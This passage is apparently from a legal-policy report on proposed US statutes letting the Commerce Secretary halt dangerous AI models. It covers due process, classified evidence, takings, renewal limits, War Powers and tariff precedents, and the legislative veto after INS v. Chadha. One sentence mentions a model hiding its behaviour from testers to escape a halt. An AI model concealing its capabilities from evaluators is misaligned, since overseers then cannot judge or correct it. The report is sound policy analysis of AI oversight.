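Officials may also defend their first decision instead of reconsidering it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same Secretary issues the provisional order, chooses any hearing officer and signs the final order. A different team for the second round of tests would help, as would the second certifier proposed earlier.

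### Canada's test of "reasonable grounds"

A Canadian case shows how judges might review an emergency declaration based on thin evidence, although the country's highest court has yet to rule.

The Emergencies Act replaced the War Measures Act in 1988. Under the older law, the government's proclamation was conclusive evidence that a war or insurrection existed, so judges had nothing to check. The bill for the new act originally let Cabinet act when it was "of the opinion" that an emergency existed. The government changed this to a belief on "reasonable grounds." The Federal Court of Appeal quotes the minister responsible as saying the change would let people challenge a declaration in court.

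To declare a public order emergency, Cabinet must have reasonable grounds to believe that a threat to Canada's security amounts to a national emergency. The act uses the definition of a security threat from the law that governs CSIS, Canada's intelligence service. The relevant part requires serious violence, or the threat of it, for a political, religious or ideological purpose. The situation must also be beyond the capacity or authority of a province, and other Canadian laws must be insufficient to deal with it.

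Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's government used the act for the first time on February 14, 2022. Protesters, many of them opposed to COVID-19 rules, had blocked central Ottawa with trucks for more than two weeks. Others had blockaded border crossings, including a bridge that carries over $390 million in trade a day, according to the Attorney General of Canada's *Applicant's Memorandum of Argument* (2026). That morning police had seized 14 firearms at a blockade in Coutts, Alberta. The emergency measures banned some public gatherings and directed banks to freeze certain protesters' accounts. The government revoked the declaration after nine days.

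The act requires a public inquiry after an emergency. The Public Order Emergency Commission (2023) examined more than 85,000 documents and heard 76 witnesses, and its head, Justice Paul Rouleau, concluded that Cabinet had met the legal threshold. But he did not consider the factual basis "overwhelming" and said that reasonable and informed people could disagree, as CPAC's *The Commission's Report* records.

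In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court disagreed, ruling that there had been no national emergency as the act defines it. He wrote that he had at first leaned toward the government and might have supported the decision had he been present when it was made.

Three appeal judges unanimously upheld his ruling in January 2026. The Federal Court of Appeal's *2026 FCA 6* (2026), a summary of the judgment, adds that the measures violated protesters' freedom of expression and their right against unreasonable searches. The judges accepted that Cabinet has wide discretion over whether to declare an emergency once the legal conditions exist. They gave it much less latitude on whether it had reasonable grounds to believe that those conditions existed, which was an objective question. The government needed "compelling and credible information" that there was a threat, but did not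 have to prove that there was one.

Apart from Coutts, the judges found little hard evidence of serious violence. CSIS had concluded that the protests did not meet the definition of a security threat. Canada's top civil servant requested another assessment on February 14, but Cabinet acted before it was complete. According to the final memo to Trudeau, the protests met the definition, but this conclusion "may be vulnerable to challenge." The blockades did real economic damage, but the court held that purely economic harm was not serious violence.

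The Supreme Court of Canada agreed on October 22, 2026 to hear the government's appeal and cross-appeals from two civil liberties groups (Bronskill, 2026, *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal*). The government complained that the lower courts were "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight" (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Lower courts’ reasoning ‘neuters’ Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court*). The Canadian Civil Liberties Association replied that the government was repeating arguments it had already lost.

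The hindsight argument has some force against Mosley's ruling, because he acknowledged having hindsight and a fuller record than Cabinet. It is weaker against the appeal court, which relied heavily on gaps that Cabinet could have seen at the time. A Secretary of Commerce could avoid the same mistake by waiting for any technical assessment that officials have requested, or by explaining in the finding why the danger was too urgent to wait for it. If the department's own experts see no serious risk, the Secretary should explain the disagreement in the finding.

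The FRONTIER Act's threshold of $1 billion in damage to property could raise a similar problem to Canada's strict definition. If an AI system stopped trade at several ports without damaging anything, a court might hold that lost business did not count as damage to property, however large the losses.

American judges might be more lenient. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026) observes that courts in Britain and similar legal systems have usually deferred to governments that declare emergencies, and Lawfare calls Canada a notable exception. Even in Canada, the first ruling on a nine-day emergency came almost two years after it ended.

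### The right to a hearing

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving anyone of property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a hearing before the government acts. In urgent cases the hearing can come afterwards. The leading example relevant to a halt statute is *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988).

A federal grand jury indicted James Mallen, the president of an Iowa bank, for making false statements. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, then suspended him without a hearing. The law entitled him to a hearing within 30 days of his request and gave the agency another 60 days to decide. The Supreme Court unanimously held that a wait of up to 90 days was not automatically too long. It weighed the harm to Mallen, the government's reasons for the delay and the chance that the suspension was a mistake. The Court gave the indictment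 considerable weight because the grand jury, an independent body, had already found probable cause to believe that he had committed a serious crime.

The FRONTIER Act's hearing is much faster, with a decision due within 30 days of the company's request. But nobody independent has to support the Secretary's accusation. In Tern's case, the outside auditor's report might serve the same purpose as the indictment. If the Secretary had only a competitor's complaint, a court would have more reason to worry about a mistake. Congress could deal with this by requiring a decision within ten days whenever no independent auditor or inspector has confirmed the danger.

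The Kill Switch Act is harder to defend. It guarantees a company a hearing before the department can fine it, but not before or after a shutdown. Short of going to court, the company can only ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary can refuse by not responding. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer after a drug test on his horse. The Supreme Court held that the state could suspend him before a hearing, but ruled against the state because its law did not assure him a prompt hearing afterwards.

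In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider due process a negligible obstacle to requiring developers to get government approval. They still advise lawmakers to define a company's "entitlement" to develop a model and specify when it begins. Due process is a more serious issue for a halt, because a company already running a lawful model has more to lose than one waiting for permission.

### Classified evidence

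At a hearing under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must give the company "all information" behind the order. The bill allows redactions in published orders and allows classified annexes in reports to Congress, but makes no exception for classified material at the hearing. If an intelligence agency learned from a foreign source that spies had stolen a model, the Secretary would have to show that evidence to the company or not base the order on it.

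The Constitution does not require this much. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged a presidential order to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the company had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but not to see classified material.

If the Secretary could withhold classified evidence without safeguards, an official could hide weak or embarrassing evidence by classifying it. Congress could require the Secretary to first give the company an unclassified summary and show the full material to a lawyer for the company who has a security clearance. The lawyer could not discuss the secrets with the company's engineers, who might be the only people able to spot a technical error, so the government should also have to clear at least one technical expert chosen by the company.

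### The bar on early review

The FRONTIER Act bars most lawsuits before a final order. This is defensible, because a judge with only a few days to learn the subject might lift the halt on a dangerous model, and the company gets a hearing in the meantime. But courts would normally never review a halt as short as the one in June.

The exception for constitutional claims is also narrow. It covers claims that section 8, or the Secretary's "structure or authority," violates the Constitution. The bill does not clearly let a company sue before a final order if it accepts that section 8 is valid but argues that the Secretary used it to punish the company's political speech. Courts would probably allow the suit, because the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must speak clearly to bar constitutional claims, but drafters should settle the question in the bill's text.

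The criminal penalties make the gap more serious, because an executive who willfully defied a provisional order could face ten years in prison even if no court had examined the order. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court allowed the government to prosecute people for breaking wartime price controls without giving them a chance to contest the controls at trial. But those defendants could have challenged the controls earlier in a special court. A developer under a provisional order might have no court to go to.

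Congress could fix most of this without letting judges lift orders in the first few days. Within a week of the company's hearing, a judge could check whether any adequate evidence supported the order, which would stay in force until the judge ruled. A company should also be able to sue after a provisional order has ended, because a ruling that the order was unlawful would make the Secretary more careful next time, even though it would come too late to save the company's sales.

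### When a long halt becomes a taking

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. A regulation can count as a taking if it goes too far, even if the government never takes possession of the property. If a court found that a halt was a taking, the halt could continue, but the government would have to compensate the owners.

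The length of a temporary ban does not by itself decide whether the ban is a taking. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court considered two bans that together stopped landowners near Lake Tahoe from building for 32 months while officials planned how to protect the lake. The Court refused, by six votes to three, to treat every temporary ban as a taking. Courts must weigh the economic damage, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. The majority suggested that bans lasting more than a year might deserve special skepticism. A halt under the FRONTIER Act would pass one year during its third 90-day renewal.

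AI companies could argue that *Tahoe-Sierra* does not apply to them. The Court reasoned that land recovers its value once a ban ends, but after 32 months a frontier model would probably be obsolete. The government would answer that the Court has traditionally given owners of business property less protection against new rules than it has given landowners, and that nobody has a right to use property in a way that endangers the public.

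The government could also cite *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered the closure of gold mines it considered nonessential, hoping the miners would move to more useful work. The order lasted until the middle of 1945. The Supreme Court held that the owners had no right to compensation, even though their mines had endangered nobody. The Court relied heavily on the demands of war, so the government could not count on the same result in peacetime.

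A halt on one company would be easier to challenge in court than one on the whole industry, because the company could argue that the government had singled it out to pay for something that benefits everybody. Compensation could be large. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in about $181 billion over 32 months, though a court would base compensation on the value of the property taken, not on lost sales. Congress could set up a fund in advance to pay companies whose models turned out to be safe. This would make a mistaken halt fairer, but a Secretary who had to answer for the payments might hesitate to order a justified one.

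## How long a halt order runs and how it is renewed

A mistaken halt does more damage the longer it lasts, so a statute needs a date by which an official must justify the order again or let it end. Existing emergency laws set that date from two weeks to five months ahead.

| Power | Time limit | What happens when time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of trading in a stock by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 business days | Trading can resume, and the SEC cannot suspend the stock again on the same facts |
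| British emergency regulations | 30 days, or 7 days after ministers present them to Parliament if both houses have not approved them | The regulations lapse, but ministers can make new ones |
| Use of American forces in hostilities under the War Powers Resolution | 60 days, plus up to 30 for a safe withdrawal | The President must end the operation unless Congress has authorized it or extended the period |
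| Public health emergency declared by the Secretary of Health and Human Services | 90 days | The declaration lapses unless the Secretary renews it, which the same facts can justify |
| Import surcharge under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 | 150 days | The surcharge lapses unless Congress passes a law extending it |

The rules for renewing an order matter more than the number of days it runs. The Department of Health and Human Services declared COVID-19 a public health emergency in January 2020, and Secretaries in two administrations kept renewing the declaration until May 2023. In March 2025 the department renewed an opioid declaration dating from October 2017. A 90-day limit constrains little when one official can reset it on unchanged facts. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Secretary of Commerce can renew a 90-day order only on current facts.

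### What should set the length

Congress seldom explains why it chose a particular number of days. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026) traces that law's limit to August 1971, when President Nixon put a surcharge of up to 10 percent on many imports to pressure other countries into negotiating over exchange rates. He lifted it after 127 days, once ten other major economies agreed to a devaluation of the dollar. Congress later authorized surcharges of up to 15 percent for up to 150 days, limits that appear to be Nixon's figures plus a margin.

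The June 2026 halt, the only comparable AI precedent, lasted 18 days, but it concerned a known flaw and a company eager to settle. A better basis for the length of a halt order is how long it takes to find out whether a danger is real. METR published its investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face in August, so a few weeks can be enough to reconstruct an incident. Repairing a model takes longer, because engineers have to change its training or safeguards and testers then have to repeat their work. Six weeks for the investigation and three months for one round of repairs are reasonable guesses, and close to what the FRONTIER Act allows.

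If Congress is to have time to respond before a halt order expires, the order must last at least as long as Congress needs to act. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 sets deadlines for Congress by counting back from day 60. If a member introduces a measure to authorize the fighting by day 30, a committee in that house has until day 36 to report it, and a floor vote follows within three days. The other house's committee must report by day 46, and negotiators must settle any differences between the two houses' versions by day 56. Either house can vote to abandon this timetable.

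Thirty days of legislative work would barely fit inside a 45-day order, and would not fit at all if the Secretary issued the order as members left for the August recess, which usually lasts about five weeks. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act addresses this by requiring the Speaker to recall the House of Commons from a long recess. Under a weaker provision in the War Powers Resolution, congressional leaders must ask the President to convene Congress if 30 percent of the members of each house petition for it.

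A longer period also means that a halt can continue for longer after the danger has ended. If the danger from a model ends at a random moment during a 90-day order, and nobody notices until the order comes up for renewal, the company stays halted for an average of 45 days too long. Periods of 45 days would halve that excess but double the number of deadlines that a busy department can miss. If each deadline carries a 3 percent chance of an accidental lapse, the chance of ending the halt by mistake within a year is about 11 percent with 90-day periods (four deadlines) and 22 percent with 45-day periods (eight deadlines).

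The 3 percent figure is hypothetical, but the trade-off is real, and how it balances depends on how well rescission works. A company that has fixed its model has little reason to care how far away the renewal date is if it can get an honest decision on rescission within 14 days. Long periods between renewals do the most harm when the Secretary is reluctant to acknowledge that the danger has passed.

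### How much can change in 90 days

The faster the facts change, the sooner a finding goes out of date. At the 3.6-month doubling time in METR's November 2026 report, or about 110 days, AI time horizons grow over *d* days by a factor of:

2^(*d* ÷ 110)

The horizon would grow by a factor of about 1.3 over a 45-day provisional order and 1.8 over a 90-day final order. A 27-hour horizon would reach about 36 hours after 45 days, or about 48 hours after 90 days.

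This growth happens only where work continues. If an order stops one developer completely, its rivals keep advancing, and the halted company can too if the order stops only deployment, as the June letter in effect did.

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, which would put the 90-day growth factor between roughly 1.7 and 1.9. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

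A time horizon 1.8 times as long does not make a model 1.8 times as dangerous, or even as capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

Even so, growth at anything like this speed is a good reason to review a halt often. Suppose the Secretary finds in April that Tern, the invented model from earlier examples, is unusually good at breaking into computer networks. By July several rival models may be just as good, and network owners may have repaired the weaknesses Tern could exploit. Keeping only Tern switched off would then hurt its developer, Halden, without making anyone much safer. A review could also give the Secretary reason to keep the halt in place, if better tests showed that Tern was more dangerous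 than previously thought.

If a halt is meant to let safety work catch up, the same growth is a reason to make it longer and to have it cover training as well as use. Suppose testers need 120 days to examine Tern, and Halden trains a successor in the meantime. A 45-day halt would end before they finished. By the time they did finish, the successor's horizon could be more than twice Tern's, and they would have cleared a model that hardly matters any more.

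These two conclusions are compatible because the time between reviews and the total length of a halt are separate choices. A halt can last a year with a review every 90 days. A drafter who worries about endless halts should try more frequent reviews or a harder renewal process before resorting to a short maximum length.

### Ways to make renewal harder

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, requires a fresh finding for each renewal. The Secretary must also repeat any required technical assessment, and the company can challenge the renewal in court as if it were a new final order. But the company gets no new hearing, because the bill provides one only for the provisional order. By the fourth renewal, more than a year after the halt began, Halden might have had no chance to question the government's current evidence outside court.

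The Secretary can renew an order "for one or more successive periods" after making "a new finding," so a government lawyer could argue that one finding supports several periods in a row. The requirement to use the facts "at the time of renewal" suggests that each period needs its own finding, but adding "for each period" would settle the matter. The bill also sets no earliest date for the finding. Congress could require the Secretary to make it during the last three weeks of the current period, when the evidence is most recent.

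Even when each renewal requires a fresh finding, renewal can become routine, with the same official signing last quarter's reasons under a new date. One remedy is to raise the standard of evidence each time, for instance from more likely than not to clear and convincing evidence after six months. This would work well where evidence improves over time, but it could again reward a model for hiding its behavior from testers. It makes more sense to keep the standard the same and require the Secretary to explain what officials learned during the last period, what they still need to learn and why they don't know it yet.

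Shortening the renewal periods over time would force the government to examine a halt more closely the longer it lasts. An order might run for 90 days, then 60, then 30 at a time. That schedule has nine deadlines in the first year instead of four. With the same 3 percent risk at each deadline, the chance of an accidental lapse that year rises to 24 percent. The staff who should be testing the model would also spend more time writing renewals.

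Congress could instead cap the total length. Britain tried this with restrictions on terrorism suspects who had not been convicted of a crime. Under a 2011 act, the Home Secretary could control where a suspect lived and traveled for one year and extend the restrictions once. After two years, the Home Secretary needed evidence of new terrorism-related activity to impose them again. In 2021 Parliament raised the maximum to five years, after the government argued that some suspects were still dangerous when the restrictions expired. A cap on AI halts would have the same problem, because a halt would end on a known date even if the model was still dangerous. A developer close to that date would also have little reason to repair anything.

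The last option is to change who decides on renewal. The statute could require the Secretary, after about a year, to persuade a federal judge, who has no earlier decision to defend, that the danger still exists. The Secretary would apply before the order expired, and the order would stay in force until the judge ruled, so the halt would not end because of a court backlog. Congress could instead reserve the decision for itself, but with a greater risk that it would not act in time.

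It seems best to require a fresh finding every 90 days, followed by a judge's decision after a year. This keeps the number of deadlines manageable and applies the hardest test at the point where abuse is most likely. The statute could also set a cap of several years as a last resort, long enough that a developer could not simply wait for the halt to end.

### The War Powers clock

A time limit on a halt order does not help if officials can decide whether the clock has started. The 60-day clock in the War Powers Resolution starts when the President reports that American forces have entered "hostilities" or are about to, or when that report was due. If the President sends forces equipped for combat into a foreign country where no fighting is imminent, he must still report to Congress, but the clock does not start.

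In July 1982, as President Reagan considered sending troops to Lebanon, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee wrote that he was "disturbed" that Reagan might file the second kind of report. A memo to Reagan from the White House counsel (in the Reagan Library's *JGR/Chadha (5 of 9)*) acknowledged that Presidents had consistently defined hostilities more narrowly than Congress had. It advised Reagan to tell Congress, if asked, that the circumstances at the time would determine which report he filed.

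Reagan sent Marines to Lebanon without starting the War Powers Resolution's clock. After some of them died in fighting in August 1983, Congress had to pass another law to establish that the clock had started on August 29. The same law authorized the Marines to stay for 18 months.

President Obama filed a report with Congress on March 21, 2011, two days after American forces began attacking Libya. Day 60 was May 20, but the operation continued into October. In June the administration told Congress that the operation did not amount to hostilities, because American forces were mostly supporting their allies, were not fighting on the ground and faced little danger. Senior lawyers at the Pentagon and the Justice Department had reportedly disagreed. The House refused to authorize the operation, but it also rejected a bill to cut off money for most of it. A group of representatives sued, but a federal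 judge dismissed the case because they lacked standing.

The administration's reading was strained, since American aircraft and drones were still firing missiles. It succeeded because the time limit depended on a disputed word, the administration subject to that limit got to interpret the word, and nobody who objected could get a judge to rule on it.

A halt order is easier to put a time limit on, because the FRONTIER Act's clock starts when the Secretary serves the order, and that date is hard to dispute. The halted company also has the standing and the money to sue. But the Secretary can avoid the time limit by never issuing an order. An official can instead ask a developer to hold back a model and hint at what will happen if it refuses. In June 2026 one developer limited a release after a government request, and no statute set an expiry date for that request.

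### Starting again on the same facts

When a halt order reaches its time limit, officials may simply issue it again. The SEC did this in the 1970s to Canadian Javelin, a mining company. The law let the SEC suspend trading in a stock for ten days without a hearing, and the agency kept the company's shares frozen for more than a year by issuing one order after another.

Samuel Sloan, a stock trader, challenged a series of SEC orders suspending trading in a stock. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the SEC could not issue consecutive suspension orders based on the same circumstances, even if it reconsidered the need for a suspension each time. The Court called the power to suspend trading without notice or a hearing "awesome" and would not assume that Congress had meant to grant more of it than the statute stated. Although the suspension had ended, the Court still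 decided the case because short orders could otherwise escape review indefinitely.

*Sloan* would help a company that faced repeated provisional orders under a vaguely drafted statute, but not where Congress has expressly allowed renewal on the same facts, as it has for public health emergencies. Officials can also divide one situation into several. When American and Iranian forces clashed repeatedly in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988, Reagan reported each clash to Congress as a separate event, so the 60 days never ran out.

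### Day 150 of the 2026 tariffs

The most recent test of an emergency time limit came in July 2026. On February 20, within hours of losing *Learning Resources*, President Trump announced a 10 percent surcharge on imports under Section 122, which no President had used before. The surcharge began on February 24, so its 150-day limit would end on July 24.

Axios' *Trump signals new tariffs plan. Here's how Section 122 works* (2026) pointed out at the outset that a President could in theory let the Section 122 tariffs lapse, declare a new balance-of-payments emergency and get another 150 days. In mid-July, Bridges' *Trump's global tariffs set to expire soon* reported that industry insiders still thought the administration might use the same law again.

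Congress did not extend the surcharge, which expired at 12:01 a.m. on July 24. According to Holland & Knight's *And the (Tariff) Beat Goes On* (2026), new tariffs took effect at that moment under a different power in the same act, Section 301, which covers unfair foreign trade practices. The Congressional Research Service had noted in April that officials intended to spend the 150 days on the investigations they needed to impose tariffs under other laws.

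Wiseman and Anderson (2026) reported in *Trump reimposes tariffs on 60 countries using forced-labor law* that the new tariffs of 10 to 12.5 percent apply to 60 trading partners that supply 99 percent of American imports. The stated reason was that these partners had failed to keep out goods made with forced labor. Rep. Richard Neal, the senior Democrat on the House committee that handles tariffs, called that justification "too convenient to be taken seriously." Mueller (2026) reported in *Trump ducks Supreme Court with new tariffs* that the new tariffs would apply indefinitely and that administration officials denied having designed them as a replacement.

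The deadline led the administration to conduct an investigation, which Section 301 requires and Section 122 does not. It published a proposal in June and reviewed about 10,000 requests for exemptions. India's rate fell from a proposed 12.5 percent to 10 percent, which an official attributed to some countries' tighter enforcement against forced labor. But for many importers, one 10 percent tax replaced another overnight.

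The courts did not settle the matter while the surcharge was in force either. The Court of International Trade ruled against the surcharge, but the case was still on appeal at the end of August, according to Strix's *The Section 122 Surcharge Ended July 24, 2026* (2026), a customs broker's guide.

A Secretary of Commerce could copy this maneuver by sending the developer an export-control letter shortly before a halt order expired. The letter would keep the same model offline, this time citing foreign intelligence services. As with the June letter, the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause might not prevent this.

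### Drafting a limit that holds

A ban on successive orders based on the same facts is the obvious starting point. The FRONTIER Act's ban is so strict that missing a renewal has the same effect as missing a hearing deadline. If the Secretary missed Tern's renewal date by one day, the department could not halt Tern again until it had materially different facts, even if everyone agreed that the danger remained.

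Congress could allow one late renewal within 14 days of a lapse, so that a clerical error would not permanently end the halt on a dangerous model. The Secretary would have to explain the mistake in writing. The new period would end when an on-time renewal would have ended, so the government would gain no extra time by being late.

The statute should also say what counts as a different fact. Developers update their models often, and if every new version counted, the Secretary could restart the 90-day period every few weeks. A worse test result or a new incident should count, but not a new version number or evidence the department already had when it issued the first order. The bill lets the Secretary add models to an existing order by amendment but does not specify whether the amended order gets a new 90 days. The amended order should keep the original expiry date, at least for the models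 already covered.

To stop officials from delaying a judge's review by switching laws, Congress could count time offline under any federal power toward the deadline for the judge's approval. If Tern had been offline for 300 days under a halt order and Commerce then used export controls to keep it offline, the restriction would need a judge's approval 65 days later. Congress could exempt permanent rules that an agency adopts after public notice and comment, because replacing an emergency order with an ordinary rule is often a good outcome.

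It is harder to put a time limit on informal pressure. A law cannot sensibly forbid officials from asking a company to be careful, and some companies will agree because they share the concern. But Congress could require the department to notify congressional committees within three days of any request that a developer delay or withdraw a model. If the developer complied, the request would expire after 45 days unless the Secretary issued an order. Officials could still make a request by telephone and leave no record, so developers should have to report requests too.

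Companies can exploit a time limit too. Halden might take a month to give testers full access to Tern, knowing the provisional order will lapse in six weeks. Federal merger review deals with this problem by starting the last waiting period, usually 30 days, only after the merging companies have substantially complied with the government's request for documents. A halt statute could likewise extend the order by a day for each day a developer is past the deadline for providing access. A judge should be able to decide quickly whether the developer was late, because otherwise the Secretary could gain time by asking for records that do not exist.

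## What INS v. Chadha took away from Congress

Judges and expiry dates can end a mistaken halt, but members of Congress may also want the power to end one by majority vote, without the President's signature. Congress wrote that kind of power into many laws over half a century, but the Supreme Court ruled it unconstitutional in 1983. Neither House bill on AI includes it. A sponsor who needed a few more votes might still want to add it, so drafters should know what would happen to such a clause and to the halt power it was meant to control.

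### The bargain of 1932

A legislative veto is a clause that lets one or both houses of Congress, or a single committee, cancel an official's use of a power without passing a new law. The President signs the clause into law, but the later vote to use it does not go to the President.

Scholars usually trace the legislative veto to 1932, according to the Congressional Research Service. To get authority to reorganize the federal government, President Hoover offered to let either house reject his plans. A Democratic House rejected all of them in January 1933, weeks before he left office. By then Hoover was citing his Attorney General's doubts that the arrangement was constitutional.

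Later Presidents had doubts too, but they kept signing these laws because they received broader power than Congress would have granted outright. In return, Congress kept an easy way to cancel the use of that power. Several laws from the Second World War gave Roosevelt sweeping powers, including over prices and aid to allies, that both houses could end by concurrent resolution. Roosevelt signed one of them, the Lend-Lease Act, although he privately thought its veto clause was unconstitutional.

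The best legal defense of the legislative veto predated it. In 1854 Attorney General Caleb Cushing wrote that a resolution of Congress could not by itself bind a department head, but he thought it might if an earlier law had provided for it, because the President would have consented by approving that law. By 1983 Congress had put 295 veto clauses into 196 statutes.

### The House votes to deport Jagdish Chadha

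Jagdish Chadha, who was born in Kenya and held a British passport, came to the United States in 1966 on a student visa and stayed after it expired in 1972. Immigration law let the Attorney General suspend the deportation of someone who had lived in the country for seven years, had good moral character and would suffer extreme hardship if deported. In June 1974 an immigration judge found that Chadha met these conditions and suspended his deportation.

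Either house of Congress could overturn that decision until its session ended on December 19, 1975. The Supreme Court's *INS v. Chadha* (1983) describes how the House did so. On December 12, Representative Joshua Eilberg, who chaired the immigration subcommittee, introduced a resolution against Chadha and five other people. He told the House that the committee had reviewed 340 cases and that these six people did not meet the legal standard, particularly on hardship. The House passed the resolution on December 16 without a debate or a recorded vote, and members had not received copies of the text.

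The Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) ordered Chadha's deportation because the House had required it, but agreed with him in court that the veto was unconstitutional. Congress therefore had to defend its own veto clause.

### Why the veto failed

The Constitution requires a law to pass both houses and go to the President. Chief Justice Burger, writing for six justices, concluded that the House was making law when it voted against Chadha, because the vote had the purpose and effect of "altering the legal rights, duties and relations of persons" outside the legislative branch. The vote meant that Chadha, who had been allowed to stay, had to leave. Without the veto clause, Congress would have had to pass a law to force the Attorney General to deport him.

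The Constitution lets one house act alone in a few cases, such as when the House impeaches an official or the Senate approves a treaty. Burger took these specific exceptions as evidence that there were no others. He also said that a President's signature could not fix the problem, since a President cannot waive a constitutional requirement.

The Attorney General had also changed Chadha's legal position, but Burger reasoned that this did not require a new law because an official has to stay within the limits of a statute, and a court can enforce those limits. By contrast, the immigration law set no standard for the House's vote. The House only had to state that it did not favor letting someone stay.

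The same reasoning would invalidate a legislative veto in a halt statute. A halt order requires a developer to keep its model switched off, so a resolution canceling the order would change the developer's legal duties. The test covers any change in legal rights or duties, including one that lifts a burden.

### Powell's narrower ground and White's dissent

Justice Powell agreed that Chadha should win but thought the majority's reasoning was much too broad, because it would apparently invalidate every legislative veto. He would have ruled only that Congress could not decide whether a particular person met a legal standard. Courts normally make that kind of decision, and Congress had made it without any of the procedures that protect people in court.

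Powell's approach would have left some room for a veto in a halt statute. A vote to end a halt on the whole industry would concern a general rule, the kind legislatures ordinarily make. But both House bills authorize orders against named developers, and a vote on whether Halden, the invented developer from earlier examples, had made its model Tern safe would closely resemble the vote on Chadha. No other justice joined Powell's opinion, so a drafter cannot rely on this distinction.

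Justice White, dissenting, thought the Court had left Congress with a bad choice. Congress could try to write laws detailed enough to cover every future situation, or it could leave decisions to officials and lose control over them. He also pointed out that agencies routinely issue binding rules without a vote in either house. He saw no reason why Congress could delegate that much lawmaking power but not keep a check on how officials used it.

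White's first point applies strongly to AI because Congress cannot describe in advance every way a model might become dangerous. Any useful trigger will therefore leave the Secretary of Commerce some discretion. A legislative veto would have let Congress grant that discretion with less worry. Without one, Congress has to rely more on the trigger, the time limits and the courts.

Some lawyers hoped that a two-house veto might survive because it would at least meet the constitutional requirement that both houses act, even though it bypassed the President. In *Consumers Union v. FTC*, an appeals court struck down a two-house veto that Congress had used to cancel a Federal Trade Commission rule requiring used-car dealers to disclose known defects. Two weeks after *Chadha*, the Supreme Court affirmed that judgment without a written opinion, so two-house vetoes were invalid too. Because the FTC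 was an independent agency, the affirmance also meant that Congress had no special right to veto such agencies' decisions. The Court later relied on *Chadha* when it rejected the airport review board and the Comptroller General's role in budget cuts.

### The veto falls and the power survives

When a court strikes down one clause of a statute, it must decide whether the rest can remain in force, a question lawyers call severability. When the clause is a legislative veto, the answer determines whether the executive keeps the power that the veto was meant to check.

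Congress argued in *Chadha* that if the veto was invalid, the Attorney General's power to suspend deportations was invalid too. Chadha would then have been deported even though the veto was unconstitutional. Justice Rehnquist accepted this argument in his dissent because he doubted that Congress would ever have given the Attorney General the power without keeping a veto. The majority disagreed because the immigration law had a clause preserving the rest of the act if any part proved invalid, and the suspension system could work without the veto. The Attorney General therefore kept the power to suspend deportations, but Congress could no longer veto his decisions.

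The Supreme Court set out the general test in *Alaska Airlines v. Brock* (1987). A court should remove an invalid legislative veto and keep the rest of the law unless Congress would not have enacted the law without the veto. The case arose from the 1978 law that deregulated the airlines, which required them to give hiring preference to experienced workers who had lost their jobs at other airlines. The Secretary of Labor could issue regulations to carry out this requirement, subject to a one-house veto. The airlines argued that the unconstitutional veto, which Congress had never used, invalidated the whole hiring program. The Court unanimously rejected that argument.

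The hiring duty was an easy case because the statute left the Secretary little to decide. The Court acknowledged that some delegations might be so broad or controversial that Congress would have refused to make them without a strong check. The Congressional Research Service reports that lower courts have still generally preserved the underlying power, and warns that a legislative veto could therefore lead Congress to grant unchecked authority unintentionally.

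Suppose Congress adds a sentence to the FRONTIER Act that says a halt order ends if both houses pass a concurrent resolution against it. Several members who distrust the Secretary vote for the bill because of that sentence. In June 2030, the Secretary is keeping Tern switched off under a halt order, and a resolution against the order passes 240 to 195 in the House and 55 to 45 in the Senate. The Secretary announces that the resolution has no legal force and that the order stands.

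Halden could switch Tern back on and argue that Congress's veto had ended the halt. But it would risk penalties of up to $10 million a day, and its lawyers would know that courts have rejected legislative vetoes since 1983. Halden would more likely wait. The members who voted for the bill because it included a veto would have helped create a halt power they could not control.

A drafter could prevent this with an inseverability clause, which says that if the veto is invalid, the halt power is invalid too. That would protect members who want no halt power without a veto, but it would put the halt power at risk for everyone else. The first developer to receive a halt order could challenge the veto in court, and the judge would probably have to strike down the whole power, however dangerous the model was.

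In a similar case, President Carter had used his reorganization authority to transfer enforcement of age-discrimination law to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and Congress had not objected. But the reorganization statute contained a one-house veto. In *EEOC v. CBS* (1984), a federal appeals court held that the veto could not be separated from the President's authority, so the commission had no power to enforce the law against CBS. Congress confirmed the transfer by law that October. If a court struck down a halt statute for the same reason, Congress might take longer to fix it, and the dangerous model could be running in the meantime.

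Leaving the question to a judge would be little better, because nobody would know until the first lawsuit whether the country had a halt power. The sensible choice is to leave the veto out. If political bargaining requires one, a severability clause should at least state that the halt power survives without it, so that members know what they are voting for.

### How the National Emergencies Act lost its check

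The National Emergencies Act of 1976 is the best real example of what happens when a broad power outlives the veto that was supposed to limit it. Before the act, Presidents could declare emergencies with no end date, and one declared during the banking crisis of 1933 was still technically in force. Congress phased out the powers that depended on the old declarations and created a new process with three ways to keep emergencies temporary:

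- Both houses could end an emergency at any time by concurrent resolution.
- Each house had to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency.
- An emergency lapsed after a year unless the President gave notice that it would continue.

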